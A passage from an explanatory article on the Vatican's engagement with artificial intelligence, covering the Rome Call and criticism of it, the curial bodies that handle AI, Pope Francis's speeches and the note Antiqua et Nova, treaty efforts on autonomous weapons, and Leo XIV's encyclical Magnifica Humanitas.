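In 2021 Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation, a non-profit body linked to the Academy, to promote the Call and find more signatories. Benanti became its scientific director. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in January 2023. The technology company Cisco and Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, followed in April 2024. In July 2024 the organisers took the Call to Hiroshima, where sixteen more signatories joined at an event with representatives of eleven world religions. The chipmaker Qualcomm joined in June 2025.

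### What the companies gave in return

The main objection to the Rome Call, a suspicion also held in Paglia's office, is that signing lets a company appear beside the Vatican as a responsible developer while giving up very little. Nobody inspects the company's products, and it faces no penalty for breaking a promise. On the day of the signing, Fox Business' *Vatican joins IBM, Microsoft to call for facial recognition regulation* noted that it was unclear how the signatories would put the principles into practice.

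The principles are also loose enough that a breach would be hard to prove. Benanti had told journalists three days earlier that the most efficient algorithms are the ones people understand least. A company that followed the transparency principle strictly would have had to hold back some of its best systems, but the words "in principle" allow the company to release them.

Microsoft had already published six AI principles of its own in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Each has a close counterpart in the Rome Call, so the company promised the Vatican little that it had not already promised its customers. The overlap does not prove that Microsoft supplied the Vatican's principles, because many organisations were writing similar lists at the time.

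Both firms also had business reasons to be on good terms with the Church. In the week of the signing, the Vatican's children's hospital, Bambino Gesù, announced a project with IBM to build a research database on brain tumours and rare diseases. The Journal reported that some technology companies preferred voluntary guidelines to binding law. A well-publicised pledge could help them argue that law was unnecessary.

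Google and OpenAI, two of the most important developers, had not signed by June 2025, though Paglia still hoped to bring them in. They may have had little reason to sign, since executives could see Francis without doing so. A papal audience had become "a rite of passage" for rising technology chiefs, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Aidan Gomez of Cohere.

Paglia had answered several of these points before the signing. He said that the Academy was not sponsoring anyone or entering an exclusive partnership, and that it would go part of the way with the companies "without naivety". The Call was a document of shared commitments, not an official text of the Academy. He called the signatures the beginning of a movement and said companies would have to bear real costs in how they developed and distributed products.

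His reply would be stronger if he named a product that a signatory changed or dropped because of the Call. IBM and Microsoft said they had turned down business over ethical worries, but they said this at the time of the signing, so the Call cannot have been the cause. In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. Both announcements followed the signing, but they came during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which explain them better.

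A more convincing defence is that the Call's backers never meant it to replace law. The signatories asked for regulation, and Francis said in his speech that developers' good intentions were not enough. Horowitz reports that Benanti, who says he takes no money from Microsoft, does not believe the industry can regulate itself. On this view, the Call gave engineers, clergy and officials the common vocabulary they would need before they could agree on anything stricter.

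Six years later, however, the stricter part was still missing. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026), Francis's successor, told a meeting on AI organised by the Academy that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that the world now lacks institutions able to apply them, with shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people who suffer harm. He did not mention the Rome Call, but it is fairly described as a set of principles without those institutions.

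### Who does what in the Vatican

In September 2019 two other Vatican bodies, the Council for Culture and the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, held a conference at the Vatican called "The Common Good in the Digital Age", with guests from Silicon Valley. Francis told them that robots could take over dangerous work but could also be used to raise profits by depriving thousands of people of their jobs. He warned that if technical progress became an enemy of the common good, it would lead to a kind of barbarism in which the strongest make the rules.

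Francis's 2022 reform of the Curia merged the Council for Culture with the department for Catholic schools and universities. The new Dicastery for Culture and Education had both Bishop Tighe's contacts in Silicon Valley and responsibility for Catholic education. The main bodies divide the work on AI roughly as follows, with considerable overlap.

| Body | Work on AI | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Pontifical Academy for Life | Ethics of AI in medicine and care; the Rome Call | Renzo Pegoraro succeeded Paglia in May 2025 |
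| Dicastery for Culture and Education | Dialogue with technologists and universities; joint author of the doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) | José Tolentino de Mendonça became its first prefect in 2022 |
| Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith | Teaching on human intelligence and dignity; joint author of the same note | Víctor Manuel Fernández became prefect in 2023 |
| Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development | Work, poverty and peace; coordination of the Vatican's AI commission in its first year | Alessandra Smerilli has succeeded Cardinal Michael Czerny as prefect |
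| Dicastery for Communication | Vatican media, and the effects of AI on news and public debate | Paolo Ruffini became prefect in 2018; Lucio Ruiz left as secretary in June 2026 |
| Secretariat of State | Diplomacy, including talks on lethal autonomous weapons | Cardinal Pietro Parolin, in office since 2013 |

For most of this period, no office had the job of coordinating the others. Francis let several bodies follow their own contacts and interests, much as the Academy of Sciences had done in 2016. That makes it difficult to speak of a single Vatican plan for AI during his papacy.

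Leo created a coordinating commission in May 2026. Its members come from the first five bodies in the table and from the pontifical academies of Sciences and of Social Sciences, according to *Pope Leo XIV*, a page about the commission from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. The Secretariat of State is an observer. The commission's legal basis is Francis's 2022 constitution, which lets heads of dicasteries set up joint commissions. Aleteia (2026) reports that the leadership may rotate after the first year.

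Czerny, now prefect emeritus, runs the Vatican's AI commission on Smerilli's behalf. "We are just getting started," he said in December 2026, in an interview reported in InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026). The group meets about once a month and hopes to propose guidelines for the Curia, dioceses and parishes on using AI.

Vatican City State, the territory around St Peter's that gives the Holy See its independence, has guidelines on AI that took effect on 1 January 2025, under Francis. Unlike the Rome Call, they are legally binding, but they cover less than half a square kilometre. They forbid uses that discriminate against people or manipulate them in harmful ways. Courts may use AI for research and organisation, but only judges may interpret the law. Vatican City State has since announced that Sister Raffaella Petrini, who heads its government, appointed a five-member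 commission to help implement the guidelines, with officials from the legal, telecommunications and security offices.

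## Francis's statements on AI, his death and his successor, 2023 to 2026

In late March 2023 a picture of Francis in a long white puffer coat spread across social media, and many people took it for a photograph. A man in the Chicago area had made it with Midjourney, an AI image generator. Benanti says the picture sharpened the pope's interest in AI. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT four months earlier. Over the next two years Francis said far more about AI than he had in the previous ten, and he began to make direct demands of governments.

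### Merit, data and the chance to change

On 27 March Francis received the participants in the Minerva Dialogues, the closed meetings with technology leaders. His staff had almost certainly drafted his speech before the picture appeared, only days earlier. In the *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), he said AI could benefit humanity, but only if its developers acted ethically. He welcomed a consensus on "inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability". That list is so close to the Rome Call's principles that advisers probably supplied it.

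Francis accepted that effort deserves reward. The central argument is that a society that judges people on merit, and forgets that they start out with different amounts of money, schooling and connections, comes to see wealth as earned and poverty as the fault of the poor. The rich can then feel excused from doing anything about poverty. Francis feared that algorithms would make this worse by treating a person's record as a measure of the person, and said that someone's "fundamental value cannot be measured by data alone".

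Francis worried partly about accuracy, because data on people's background and conduct, often collected without their knowledge, can carry society's prejudices. Engineers can try to correct for that, but his other objection would hold even if the data were perfect. A man with three convictions may well be more likely to offend again than a man with none, but he may also change, and Francis said that past behaviour should not deny anyone the chance to change.

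Courts and banks looked at people's records long before computers, and Francis didn't ask them to stop. His argument is easier to defend if it is about who makes the final decision. A judge who sees a bad score can still set it aside after meeting the prisoner, but software that decides alone allows no mercy unless someone designs it to. A Catholic participant had made much the same point to Hoffman about sentencing.

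The end of the speech sounds more like Francis. He retold a story about the Tower of Babel in which people lament a fallen brick but say nothing when a worker falls. He also spoke of resolving tensions in a way that "does not destroy the poles in tension", an idea familiar from his years studying Guardini.

### The call for a treaty

Francis made his most ambitious political request in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He dated it 8 December, and the Vatican released it on 14 December. He preferred the plural term "forms of intelligence" because each system imitates only some functions of the human mind. He also called them "socio-technical systems" because their effects on people depend on their design, their owners' aims and where they are used. He therefore argued that nobody can assume AI will do good.

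He then argued that presuming developers will behave responsibly is not enough. He wanted public bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the people affected, including those whose mortgage, job or asylum claim might depend on an algorithm. Since AI crosses borders, he urged states to agree on a "binding international treaty" governing its development and use.

Francis's proposal for a treaty takes up one sentence. He did not list the practices it should forbid, or say who would inspect companies and punish violations. He said that regulation should encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and that the poor and powerless should have a voice in it. The proposal reads as an appeal for governments to start negotiating.

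Francis again used his rule that realities are greater than ideas, this time to argue that some part of life will always escape calculation. He warned that people who try to overcome every limit through technology may lose control of themselves and end up under a "technological dictatorship". White used that phrase in the first sentence of the news report *Pope Francis calls for international treaty on artificial intelligence*.

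He repeated the treaty appeal a few weeks later in *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart* (2024), his message for the Church's annual day on communications, which mainly concerned journalism and truth. He said he had been the subject of deepfakes, which are convincing but false images or recordings. He asked how platforms could take responsibility for what they publish, as newspapers do, and how readers could learn where a text or picture came from. By "wisdom of the heart" he meant the ability to see how the parts of a situation fit together and what follows from a decision, and he said that people could not get it from machines. He opened with Guardini, who in the 1920s had urged his readers not to reject the new and had warned that solving technical problems requires a deeper kind of human being.

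### The G7 speech

On 14 June 2024 Francis flew by helicopter to Borgo Egnazia, a resort in southern Italy, to address the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, hosted the summit. Francis was the first pope to speak at a G7 summit (White, 2024). Because speakers had a time limit, he read out only part of his text and the rest went into the official record, according to *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, from the US bishops' conference (USCCB).

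The full text, in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), starts from the idea that AI is "above all else a tool". Unlike a knife, which does only what its user does with it, an AI system can adapt to a task and select its own means to a goal. Francis therefore distinguished a machine's choice among options, made by fixed criteria or statistical inference, from a human decision, which also involves weighing what the options are worth and answering for the result. He linked human decision-making to *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom.

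His main example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence at home. It predicts whether the prisoner will offend again from categories such as the type of crime and behaviour in prison, but it may also use ethnic origin or credit rating. An old unpaid parking fine could count against a prisoner. A judge who simply follows the score in practice leaves the decision to the machine. Francis asked governments to keep "a space for proper human control" over such choices.

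He then applied the same principle to war. Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack, and he asked governments to reconsider their development and ultimately ban their use. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he said. Six months earlier, in the peace message, he had asked only for adequate human oversight of weapon systems. This was the first of his major texts on AI to call for a ban, though the Holy See's diplomats had been arguing for one at the United Nations since 2014.

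The technical part of the speech is weaker. Francis said that generative AI searches big data for information and rearranges it, without developing new analyses or concepts. In fact, a language model learns patterns from its training text and uses them to produce new sentences, and it can arrive at results that nobody had written down. Francis's worry that students would take fluent repetition for truth does not depend on his mistaken description.

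Francis also referred to the ethical moderation of algorithms "that I call 'algor-ethics'". The word was Benanti's.

### *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican's most detailed text on AI from Francis's papacy is the doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova* ("ancient and new"), dated 28 January 2025. Two Vatican departments, the Dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education, produced its 117 paragraphs. Their prefects, Cardinals Fernández and Tolentino de Mendonça, signed it with two of their secretaries, Armando Matteo and Paul Tighe. Tighe had by then been talking to people in Silicon Valley for more than eight years. The note quotes Francis throughout, but it is the work of his officials. He approved it at an audience on 14 January and ordered its publication.

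The note begins with what people mean by intelligence. AI researchers usually judge it by results. In the Turing test, for instance, a machine counts as intelligent if a person can't tell its behaviour from a human's. The two dicasteries object that this measures how well a machine performs certain intellectual tasks and ignores how it produces the answers. They say human intelligence belongs to the whole person.

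The note draws on Thomas Aquinas, who described two ways in which the same intelligence works. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio* is the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. People do both as creatures with bodies, who learn from one another and want to know what is true and good. An illness, a reconciliation or a sunset can teach a person something that no device working only with data could learn. The note concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that it is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

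A reader who doesn't share the theology may think this proves too little, because it describes how human understanding develops, and a machine might reach the same abilities in another way. The note says that AI often rivals or surpasses people in speed and skill and can suggest solutions its programmers did not foresee, which is a better description than the one in the G7 speech. It also says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether it could later.

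The argument about dignity is stronger because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. If people's worth came from their abilities, a more capable machine would make them worth less, and so would old age or a coma. The note bases human worth on creation in the image of God, so no advance in AI can reduce it. A secular reader could reach the same conclusion from human rights.

The later paragraphs apply this to particular cases. The note says that people must remain responsible at every stage for decisions made with AI, and that nobody should present an AI system as a person. It warns that children who get used to chatbots may start to treat teachers as dispensers of information. It also mentions AI's energy and water use. It says that some researchers' fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but it treats misuse by malicious people as the more immediate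 danger.

### Paris and the resistance to binding rules

In February 2025 France hosted an international summit on AI in Paris. Francis did not attend, but he sent President Emmanuel Macron a message repeating the demand for human control he had made at the G7. He contrasted how algorithms work with the human heart, the subject of his last encyclical, *Dilexit Nos* (2024), and praised the organisers for involving so many countries and experts. He hoped AI would help scientists protect the environment, but acknowledged that it uses a lot of energy.

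The summit showed how far governments were from a treaty. Dozens of countries signed a non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, told the meeting that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, another US official, told the United Nations that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

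The Wall Street Journal had reported that some technology companies also preferred voluntary guidelines. There is a reasonable case for that position, since treaties take years to negotiate, AI changes in months, and strict rules may hold back only the countries that obey them. The G7 already had a voluntary code of conduct for developers, which, according to Dulle, drew on the Rome Call.

The Vatican answers that voluntary promises leave companies to judge themselves. Francis had asked the Minerva participants whether existing institutions could hold technology companies accountable, and he told the G7 that politics had to create the conditions for good use of AI. *Antiqua et Nova* adds that regulation should keep every legal entity accountable for its use of AI and the consequences. The argument is convincing on why good intentions aren't enough, but it doesn't address the practical problem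 that many leading developers are American, and a treaty without the United States would reach them only when they did business elsewhere.

No worldwide treaty of the kind Francis wanted existed in late 2026. The closest is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Holy See took part in the negotiations, and the United States signed under President Biden. The convention binds the states that ratify it, but leaves them considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies and exempts national security. In August 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, neither of which can make binding rules.

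The talks on autonomous weapons have gone on longer. A group of government experts meets in Geneva under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons and works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three opposed. The United States joined Russia in opposing a new resolution the following year.

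The Geneva group had until a review conference in November 2026 to settle on elements of a possible agreement. States would still have to turn those elements into a treaty and ratify it, so the ban that Francis asked for was not in force at the end of that year. Supporters of the ban could go through the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, but the countries that build the weapons could then refuse to join.

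### Death and conclave

Francis entered the Gemelli hospital in Rome on 14 February 2025 with bronchitis, which developed into pneumonia in both lungs. He stayed for more than five weeks. On Easter Sunday, 20 April, he blessed the crowd in St Peter's Square. He died the next morning, at 88, after a stroke and heart failure. Cardinal Giovanni Battista Re led the funeral in the square on 26 April. At his own request, Francis was buried outside the Vatican, in the basilica of Santa Maria Maggiore.

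The cardinals discussed AI in their meetings before the conclave, among many other subjects. On 8 May they elected Robert Prevost, who took the name Leo XIV. Prevost, an American, had spent much of his career as a missionary and bishop in Peru. Francis had brought him to Rome in 2023 to head the department that helps choose bishops.

Two days later, the new pope told the cardinals why he had chosen the name Leo. Leo XIII had written the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* in 1891 about workers' wages, property and unions during industrialisation. The new pope said the Church now had to respond to "another industrial revolution and to developments in the field of artificial intelligence". According to The Pillar's *'Magnifica humanitas'*, commentators from then on expected his first major teaching document to deal with AI.

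### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed that document, the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican's *Presentazione della Lettera Enciclica "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026) records that he himself spoke at its launch on 25 May, a task popes usually leave to cardinals.

The encyclical goes furthest beyond Francis's statements on AI in its authority. Francis discussed AI in speeches and annual messages and approved a note on it by two dicasteries, but he never devoted an encyclical to it. Leo made AI the setting for an 82-page encyclical, which will make it harder for bishops and Catholic universities to treat AI as a specialist interest.

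Much of the content repeats Francis's concerns. The Catholic Herald (2026) reports that Leo warned against algorithms that may deny people healthcare, employment or security, which recalls Francis's list of mortgages, jobs and asylum claims. He also warned against the exploitation of personal data, as Francis had in 2020. The danger of concentrating technological power in a few hands already appears in both *Laudato si'* and *Antiqua et Nova*.

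Leo's language on weapons is more alarmed than Francis's. Francis had asked states to introduce more human control, which implied that they still could. JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* quotes Leo warning of autonomous systems "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively". Leo also said that AI itself must be "disarmed", which goes beyond Francis's description of AI as a tool whose benefit or harm depends on its use.

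Francis came to AI through Guardini and the environment and saw it as part of the technocratic paradigm, while Leo tied his encyclical to a text about labour. This is a difference of emphasis, since Francis had also written about displaced workers. Cardinal Fernández, who had signed *Antiqua et Nova*, said at the launch of Leo's encyclical that it was not simply "on" AI but about the human person in an age shaped by technological power.

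Early coverage focused on the encyclical's appeal to disarm AI and its warning about weapons. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI amid increased reliance* judged that the text significantly strengthened the Church's voice in debates on AI, work and war. This is a friendly assessment, since the agency belongs to the US bishops. Governments and companies had no obligation to act on the encyclical.
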